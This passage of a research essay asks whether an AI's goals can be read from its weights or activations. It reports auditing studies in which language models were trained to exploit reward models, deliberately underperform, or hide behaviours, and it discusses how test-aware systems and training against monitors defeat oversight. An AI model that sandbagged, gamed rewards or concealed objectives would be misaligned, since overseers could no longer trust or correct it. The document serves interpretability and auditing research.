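The team concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The evidence for internal search is strong, although they left 21 channels unlabelled and can't explain how the network determines when to switch between boxes. The evidence that Wentworth's method would work on it is weaker. The network reads the positions of the marked squares from each new picture, so one can easily send a box somewhere else by changing the picture. But the aim of getting boxes onto marked squares seems to be spread over the kernels that start, extend and stop the paths, and nobody has found a single place where one could replace that aim with another.

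### Claims that need no worldly content

The corridor and Sokoban examples allow a rough sorting of claims about goals.

| Claim | Can someone establish it without knowing what the variables stand for in the world? |
|---|---|
| It searches among options | Yes, if the parts of the search are separate enough to recognise |
| It prefers the route that connects first | Yes, once the search is understood |
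| Its target is fixed | Yes, if this means the target stored inside it |
| Two copies share a target | Yes, with the same qualification |
| It plans its actions | Only if the outputs are known to be actions |
| It wants cheese, or boxes on marked squares | No |
| Its goal is harmless | No |

Several of these claims would be useful to a safety team. If a company says its system has no lasting target, an investigator who finds one has learned something important, even if she can't tell what it is. She could also compare last month's version with this month's and raise an alarm if the stored target had changed.

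The qualification about stored targets matters, though. Swapping the corridor agent's sensors changed what it sought but left its stored target as it was.

Even copies with the same sensors can be trying to bring about different things. Suppose two copies of an agent each have the goal "cheese in the cupboard around here". If they are in the same kitchen, they will fill the same cupboard. If they are in different kitchens and there is only one piece of cheese, each will try to take it from the other. An investigator could confirm that their stored targets match exactly and still not know whether the agents would help each other or fight.

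## Can a trained reader name the goal from weights or activations?

An investigator who finds a stored target but can't tell what it stands for could train a second network to name the goal. The training data would be the weights or activations of many networks whose goals she already knows, each labeled with that network's goal.

Researchers have built two kinds of reader. One works from a network's weights, or from the difference between its weights before and after further training. The other works from activations, so someone must first choose an input and run the network on it.

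### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard trained classifiers to identify a neural network's task from its raw weights, but neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. The weights came from up to 1,000 "linear feed-forward" networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A linear boundary could separate the groups, so the networks could learn either task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases might explain the failure, but they conclude that goals "are not directly encoded", because many different sets of weights can realise the same goal.

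They don't say how many layers the networks had, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units:

p = 2x

q = 3y

output = p − q

If we list the weights into p, the weights into q and then the output weights, we get 2, 0, 0, 3, 1, −1. If we swap the two hidden units, the list becomes 0, 3, 2, 0, −1, 1. Every entry has changed, but the output is still 2x − 3y. Reversing the sign of every weight would also leave the output the same, because the two sign changes on each path cancel.

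The sign reversal is especially bad for a linear reader, which multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results. If it gives one network a score of 5, it gives the reversed network −5. Networks usually start from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, so both versions are about equally common whichever task the networks learn. This makes the scores almost useless for identifying the task, unless one task tends to produce larger weights. A non-linear reader could learn to undo the scrambling, but ten hidden units can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and this reader had at most 1,000 examples to learn from.

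Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together removes the problem. The product has a weight of 2 on x and −3 on y, whatever the order or signs of the hidden units. In a linear network, those two weights determine the whole function. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had several layers, their readers may have missed information that multiplying the layers would have recovered.

The failure would be harder to explain in a single-layer network. The weights would directly define the function, so two tasks with clearly different boundaries should give clearly different weights. The readers could still fail if both tasks had almost the same boundary, but then a network that had learned one task would also have learned the other.

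In either case, someone with the weights and the two sets of points could calculate which set a network sorts correctly. The experiment supports the claim that a goal isn't stored at a fixed place in the weights where a simple reader can find it, but not the stronger claim that the weights don't determine the task even once we know what the inputs stand for. The networks were also classifiers, which don't steer anything towards an outcome, so success or failure in reading them would be weak evidence about agents.

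### Readers that work on weights

A reader of raw weights can succeed with more examples. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, took an image-recognition network with 1.2 million weights. He reset the last 400,000 and retrained them to pick out one class of picture, such as a particular kind of animal, from 999 others. He did this 60,000 times with randomly chosen classes, then trained a reader to name the class from the retrained weights.

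The reader soon overfitted to its training networks. Atkinson therefore added up to 400 copies of each network with the hidden units reordered, to teach the reader to ignore their order. Its top prediction was then correct for 71.3 per cent of new networks, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

In a smaller experiment, the reader had to choose between two tasks, as in Rajcic and Søgaard's study. Each network had learned to accept either any string made up only of the letter a, or only those with an even number of a's. The reader's squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. These networks differ from Rajcic and Søgaard's, but a researcher who stopped at 60,000 could easily have concluded that the weights did not encode the task.

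Atkinson also tested what the image reader had learned by reordering hidden units without moving their connections to match, which should make a network's behaviour more or less random. The reader got worse but still did much better than chance, so it must have relied partly on general statistics of the weights, which can remain when the network no longer works. For networks trained to recognise two classes, the reader's top ten guesses included both classes only 8.1 per cent of the time.

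### Making a language model describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used a language model as its own reader. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of the model, training each a little further so that it brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights they could add to any copy to make it answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?"

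The team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 for the same question without it. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, although it hadn't been trained on that kind of trigger.

The team trained a second adapter on copies that had learned to write news stories about one event, and asked it for the headline. Each adapter worked well on the kind of copy it was trained on and was nearly useless on the other kind.

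| Qwen3-4B | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapters also failed to find the secret codes. When retrained to report the code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suspect that finding a behaviour's trigger may be harder than naming the behaviour. An investigator might therefore learn that a model has a hidden goal without learning when it would act on it.

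Calling the adapter a reader of weights slightly overstates what it does, because it becomes part of the altered model, which then has to run on the question. The team doesn't know whether the adapter works mainly from the weights or from the activations they produce. Still, the method doesn't require finding the secret code first.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a wider range of behaviours. They used just under 600 fine-tuned copies for their main adapter. For example, some copies introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and others played down fire risks. After the first round of training, the researchers trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

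The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. An AI investigator could question each model, use the adapter and make ten guesses. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals.

Another test concerned something closer to a goal. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours, up from two without it. But it never disclosed the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. The adapter had learned from copies labelled with one behaviour each, so it had little training in identifying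 a purpose common to several behaviours.

### Reading activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their reader receives a question with some placeholder symbols in it. After the reader's second layer, the program adds an activation v from the other model to the reader's own activation h at each placeholder:

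new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

This keeps the direction of v but scales it to a size the reader is used to.

The team trained the reader on about a million examples, all with activations from the original model. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the reader to give the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The team then applied the reader to fine-tuned versions of the model without training the reader further.

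One group of these models had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In an example from the paper, the reader names both the aim of the game and the word, "tree". Across 20 such models, it found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The team also tested the reader on models that had learned facts about invented people. Given only a person's name, it correctly answered questions such as what food the person liked about 14 per cent of the time in the open models and 35 per cent in Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models could answer over 80 per cent of such questions.

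The reader often gives an answer even when it has little evidence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the reader gave answers too vague to refute, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them. Some apparent successes were explained by what the paper calls text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that, as anyone who had read the text could.

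In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the reader to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text. This and other changes raised the reader's score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, after allowing for chance. They also filtered out guesses by keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. In the Taboo game, one reader's accuracy was 46.6 per cent without this filter and 94.3 per cent on the answers that passed it, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced an answer that passed.

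### A reader without labels

All these readers learned from examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this limits such methods to cases where researchers can find out what the activations contain. Their own method uses two language models. One turns an activation h into a piece of text, and the other tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for making

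|h − rebuilt h|²

as small as possible, and nobody has to say what h means.

A private code would score just as well under the formula, so this doesn't show that a reader can learn what activations stand for from structure alone. Suppose the first model wrote "trap" wherever "cheese" was right, and the second model read "trap" as "cheese". They would rebuild every activation equally well, just as Putnam's reinterpretation of a language kept every sentence's truth value.

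In practice, the words keep roughly their usual meanings because of how the models start. When both models started as plain copies of the original model, the explanations were nonsense. The team therefore first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts behind the activations, and penalised later changes that moved them too far from this starting point. The summaries connected the activations to known inputs before the training without labels began.

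The method has found problems that its designers didn't plant. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with foreign-language answers. AI investigators with this tool also did better than others at finding the root cause of misbehaviour in a model that researchers had trained to exploit reward models, the kind of aim that the introspection adapter had failed to detect. They could find the cause without seeing the model's training data. But the explanations also include false details, such as a king the text never mentioned.

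### Where the reader gets its words

A trained reader can name a class, a topic or a secret word because someone matched many examples of weights or activations to known meanings while training it. Atkinson's reader can name picture classes because he supplied the names. The activation readers learned from texts that people or other models could already interpret. Interpretation against inputs still happened, but earlier and on other networks, as it did for the labelled word tables that help translate unlabelled ones.

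The corridor agents show a limit of this earlier work. Suppose an engineer trains a reader on agents from the factory that connects channel A to a cheese sensor and channel B to a trap sensor. She labels agents with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B "cheese", and agents with the reverse weights "trap". The reader soon labels every agent from this factory correctly. If she then gives it an agent with a weight of 1 on A from the factory that connects A to a trap sensor, it wrongly labels that agent "cheese". More training can't help, because the two factories' files are identical. If half her examples came from each factory, the same file would have each label equally often, and no reader could be right more than half the time.

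The fine-tuned language models are a much easier case because all the copies start from the same weights and use the same list of tokens, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A variable that had to do with food in the original model probably still does in the copy. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) describes a reader for the fine-tuned versions of one original model, and does not claim that it could read a model that began from different weights.

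Even within one family, a reader can overfit its training examples. Boëlle and colleagues found that a reader trained by the earlier method had nearly memorised its training models within 300 steps. They reduced the overfitting by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the reader to describe the resulting model, which tends to have some of both behaviours. On AuditBench, this raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

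A trained adapter can sometimes still work when the form of the inputs changes. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had learned to obey harmful requests written in cipher. Their adapter had not been trained on ciphers, but its answers helped identify the models' willingness to obey in 57.8 per cent of attempts. The answers never mentioned the cipher. Perhaps the models had learned to convert the cipher into the same internal variables they used for plain English, which the adapter could already interpret.

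### How would anyone know that the key still fits?

Holding back whole kinds of network from training tests a reader better than holding back a few networks of each kind. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter scored 4.76 on 100 copies it had never seen, but all of them had hidden topics, like the ones it had learned from. Its results on the news copies showed how little it had learned about fine-tuning in general.

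A trained reader also needs testing on networks with no hidden behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter tends to report behaviours from its training examples even when a model lacks them. When a version of it was tested on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0 per cent of its answers described deliberate underperformance. On models with other hidden behaviours, 15.8 per cent of its answers falsely described it. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. If one model in 100 does this, the probability rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Collecting more answers would provide limited help, because an adapter that is wrong about a model once may be wrong about it repeatedly.

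Investigators can also test a reader's answer by using it to change the model's activations and seeing whether the output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the reader's explanation of its activations to say "mouse" and rebuilt the activations from the edited text. Adding the resulting change to the model's activations altered its rhyme about half the time. If the explanation had been only a guess from the surrounding text, the change would probably not have worked.

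These checks are harder for goals, because the labels may be wrong. Researchers usually label a network with what they trained it to do. A reader trained on agents like the one in CoinRun, labelled "gets the coin", would learn to give that label to agents that just run to the end of the level, and it would pass every test that used the same labels. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' training copies never showed the behaviour in their label when tested, although leaving those copies out made no clear difference to the adapter. Atkinson notes a related tension, that researchers who could already establish the property they were interested in would not need a reader.

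A goal that nobody deliberately put into a network may have no label to check a reader's answer against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they used their reader to find out whether a model believed it was being tested, because they couldn't observe the belief. They compared test conversations with real ones, and rewrote some tests to be more realistic. The reader reported the belief more often in the tests, and less often after the rewriting. To check a reader of goals this way, an investigator would need to know which changes in a network's training or surroundings should change its goal.

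## If outside evidence is needed, must it come from behavioural tests?

An investigator can gather evidence on whether the corridor agent seeks cheese without watching it move. She can trace the cable from channel A, hold cheese in front of its sensor with the motors switched off, or read the records of the agent's training. All three kinds of evidence come from outside the weights. Like behavioural tests, each can mislead her in its own way.

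### The cable and the recordings

The input code establishes what the network's first variables measure, and so which differences in the world the network could respond to. It can be out of date if someone has moved a plug since writing the manual. More often it is correct but doesn't establish what the later variables represent.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus thought experiment, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* discusses, illustrates this. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself. An investigator with the telegraph's code could find the word "coconut" in the signals. But the octopus has no experience of coconuts, and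 Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot connect the word to them. A language model that has only received text is in a similar position. The paper replies that such a model might still represent coconuts if its success depends on a match between its internal relations and those among real things. The list of tokens can't show whether a variable stands for coconuts or for the word, because the list is the same in both cases.

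Input-response evidence goes further, because it can show that a variable deep in the network responds to a complicated pattern. It doesn't show what the variable is for, and counting what activates it can suggest the wrong label. *Use and usability* points out that an animal can benefit from a state meaning "a predator is nearby" even if the state produces many false alarms. Suppose fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and being caught loses the animal 100. If the state activates 98 times for the wind and twice for a predator, fleeing every time uses 100 units, while staying put loses 200. The state therefore benefits the animal, but an investigator who looked only at what activates it would label it "wind".

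Disconnecting the outputs also doesn't protect the recordings from a system that recognises tests. If a network processes test-like inputs differently, its activations on those inputs will differ, and calculating them by hand from the weights will give the same values as recording them. The cable and the training records avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the finished network processes any particular input.

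### What selection favoured a state for

The predator alarm seems to stand for predators because of what it does for the animal. Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories that develop this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on these theories, what a state represents depends at least partly on functions. In most versions, a thing's function is whatever effect caused selection to favour things of its kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is a function, because only pumping helped earlier animals survive. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

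Function differs from information because a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Fred Dretske's example of a doorbell whose ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and the sound would no longer carry that information. We could still say that the bell's function was to announce visitors, and that a squirrel had set it off by mistake.

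Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on what its users need. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger at that place and time, even if many splashes are false alarms. By the same reasoning, the state that makes a frog snap its tongue stands for frog food.

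Karen Neander looks instead at what the system producing the state can respond to. A frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things. They can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. On her theory, the state stands for something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has seen it correctly.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a function can come from evolution, from learning by feedback, or from helping a system to persist. He requires the system to produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The system must also exploit some relation between its internal parts and the environment, such as a correlation.

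The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge that most of this work concerns states like beliefs. David Papineau, among others, extends it to desires. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect for which selection favoured it, whether through evolution or an individual's learning from rewards. Critics object that a desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, then to survival, and selection favoured it for all of these. Papineau replies that only the most immediate effect counts, at the level of description that treats the desire as a single, unanalysed part. Philosophers dispute whether this picks out one effect. The maze network raises the same difficulty, since reaching the cheese always brought a reward in training.

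### Training as a kind of selection

Saying what training selects for requires looking at how it produces scores, and for many language models it does so in two different ways.

In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights according to the token that comes next. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people hear about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland. But the first stage selects for probable text, and by that standard the model has made no mistake, because people still write "Warsaw".

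In the second stage, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. The paper argues that this stage selects answers partly for what they mean, and so gives the model being trained a task involving Poland itself. But the training program uses only the reward model's scores and doesn't check the answers against facts about Poland. True answers, answers that reviewers like and answers that score highly are usually the same, but where they differ, training favours the ones that score highly.

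How the task is described matters in simpler cases too. *Use and usability* considers a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to navigate the maze, but if its task is to find food, the texture may show which walls it can climb to get out. A training record contains the mazes and rewards, but someone still has to decide how generally to describe what the rewards were for.

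The behavioural record also doesn't show which variable is responsible for the behaviour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* stresses that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. It therefore recommends tracing the mechanism inside a language model to find which components use a state and how that use contributes to success at a task.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises a more basic objection. Teleosemantics explains why a state has one content and not another, but it assumes that the rest of the system already uses the state as a guide to something, and doesn't explain how any system first came to do so. Wu thinks this matters for language models because they may encode the statistics of text very well without any state that represents something in the full sense, which includes being able to misrepresent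 it. If so, their training history would not give them goal content. An investigator would still need to know what outcomes such a model tends to bring about, since an unwanted outcome does the same damage whether or not a representation led to it.

### Two goals that training never separated

A complete training record can still fail to distinguish two goals, as when the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent approaches whichever object has the higher score, where

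score = r × red + k × key.

Here red is 1 for a red object and 0 for any other, key is 1 for a key and 0 for any other, and r and k are weights. In training, every key is red and nothing else is. Training pushes the score of a red key towards 1, so any r and k that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

Because red and key are always on together, each training step changes r and k by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. An agent that starts with r at 0.6 and k at 0 ends with r at 0.8 and k at 0.2, and an agent that starts with the two values swapped ends with them swapped. Given a choice between a red ball and a blue key, the first agent goes to the ball and the second goes to the key.

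The two agents learned from the same examples with the same target scores, so we can't use those records to tell which is which. We can tell from the weights if we also have the input code, or from a single behavioural test with a ball and a blue key. Teleosemantics doesn't obviously help. Neander's approach would decide the matter if the agents could detect only colour or only shape, but they can detect both.

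Sometimes a system pursues something other than what we would infer from its record. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state stands for the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly go there.

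Millikan accepts this consequence, and others defend it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill. On Neander's theory, the state stands for red. Whichever theory is right about content, someone trying to keep the kimu alive would do better to expect them to follow the flag. An investigator who infers a network's goal from what its training was good for could mispredict its behaviour in the same way.

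### A network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical copy of him. The copy, now known as Swampman, talks just as he would, and his friends can't tell the difference. But selection never shaped any part of it, so on standard teleosemantic theories it has no beliefs or desires.

A random-number generator could in principle produce the corridor agent's file, digit for digit. On those theories, the agent made from this file would have no goal. It would still reach the cheese as reliably as the trained agent if it were connected to a cheese sensor.

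Defenders of teleosemantics have several replies. Millikan and Neander hold that Swampman has no thoughts, however strange that seems. We can imagine him having them, but people in 1700 could also have imagined water that wasn't H2O, which is impossible. Papineau argues that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature is no counterexample. Bence Nanay drops the requirement of a selection history and ties function to what would help an organism now. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, drops that requirement too. On its account, Swampman's thoughts would have meaning because we can understand them well as aiming to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by a desire to win.

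On Shea's account, Swampman could acquire content by learning. A file of random weights that nobody changes would not learn, but it might still acquire content through persistence if its owner kept it running because it found cheese.

These replies disagree about what gives a state its content, but an investigator can use training history as evidence without taking a side. Trained agents far outnumber weight files that arose by chance, and what training rewarded is usually a fair guide to what an agent will do. She would go wrong only if she concluded that a file with no training history must be harmless.

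### Behaviour and the hidden objective

Behavioural tests can show which outcomes a system brings about in the situations they cover, and a well-chosen situation can distinguish between goals that training did not. They fail when nobody thinks of the right situation, or when the system acts well because it is being tested. Researchers have tried to measure how much other evidence helps by giving a model an objective and asking people to identify it.

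Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In a different auditing game, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

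Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of evidence contributes, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each of their models 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Adding a tool that removed the chat format and had the model continue many varied pieces of text raised the rate to 58.0 per cent, more than any other added tool did. This tool also provides behavioural evidence, since it uses only the model's outputs.

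Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then been trained on answers that concealed it. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points when the concealment training also penalised confessions.

One model was quietly sceptical of laws regulating AI. An investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder that picked out internal units related to AI governance, and in 15 with the best behavioural tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped to expose this, but when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which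 revealed something about the model's training examples. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

These percentages depend on the investigator's skill as well as its tools. When it was given the simplest text-continuation tool, it left the tool unused in two thirds of runs. In a model that cheated on programming tests, it also saw internal units related to the format of programming problems but failed to guess the behaviour. A more capable investigator might get more from the same internal evidence. The models may also be unusually easy to interpret, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces.

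### What a second source adds

Even an imperfect internal reading can be valuable if its errors differ from those of the behavioural test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have an unwanted goal. All 900 systems without one pass a behavioural test, and so do half of the 100 that have one. A system that passes therefore has a 50 in 950 chance, or about 5.3 per cent, of having an unwanted goal.

An investigator now reads the internals of these 950 systems. Her method gives the verdict "good" for 90 per cent of good systems and 20 per cent of bad ones, whether or not they can pass the test. That is 810 good systems and 10 bad ones, so the probability that a system with this verdict is bad falls to 10/820, or about 1.2 per cent. The other 90 good systems and 40 bad ones get the opposite verdict, and for them the probability rises to 40/130, or about 31 per cent.

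Suppose instead that she had developed her method by labelling every system that passed the behavioural test "good", and that it learned to reproduce those labels perfectly. It would judge all 950 systems "good", and the probability would stay at 5.3 per cent. The method would look flawless when she checked it against its labels, even though it was wrong about half of the bad systems. To find its real error rate, she needs systems whose goals she knows in some other way.

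Even a correct error rate can make the method look better than it is. Across all 100 bad systems, the method wrongly approves 20. If its errors are independent of the test's, 10 of those 20 are among the 50 that passed the test. But systems that can fool the test may also be more likely to fool the reading. If all 20 had passed the test, 20 bad systems would remain alongside the 810 good ones, and the probability that an approved system is bad would be about 2.4 per cent, twice as high as before.

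Several ordinary choices affect how far the errors overlap.

| Choice | More likely to share errors | More likely to keep them separate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the internal reading | Results of the behavioural test | Goals that researchers deliberately trained in and checked |
| Inputs | The same prompts for both | Prompts from ordinary use for the reading |
| Judge | One language model labels the variables and grades the test | Different judges, each checked separately |
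| Input code | Both rely on the same manual | Someone also inspects the sensors |
| Order of work | The investigator sees the test result first | She records her verdict first |

Training all the example systems the same way is another source of shared error. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built this way can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases. They had refined their own tools on 12 models without the concealment training that penalised confessions, which may partly explain why the internal tools did worse on models with it.

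Developers can also make a reliable reading unreliable by training against it. If they keep adjusting a system until the reading is "good", they select for whatever produces that result, which could be a good goal or a bad one that the reading fails to detect. The 20 per cent error rate came from systems that had not been trained this way, so it would no longer apply. An investigator can avoid this by keeping at least one reading out of training and using it only for the final check.
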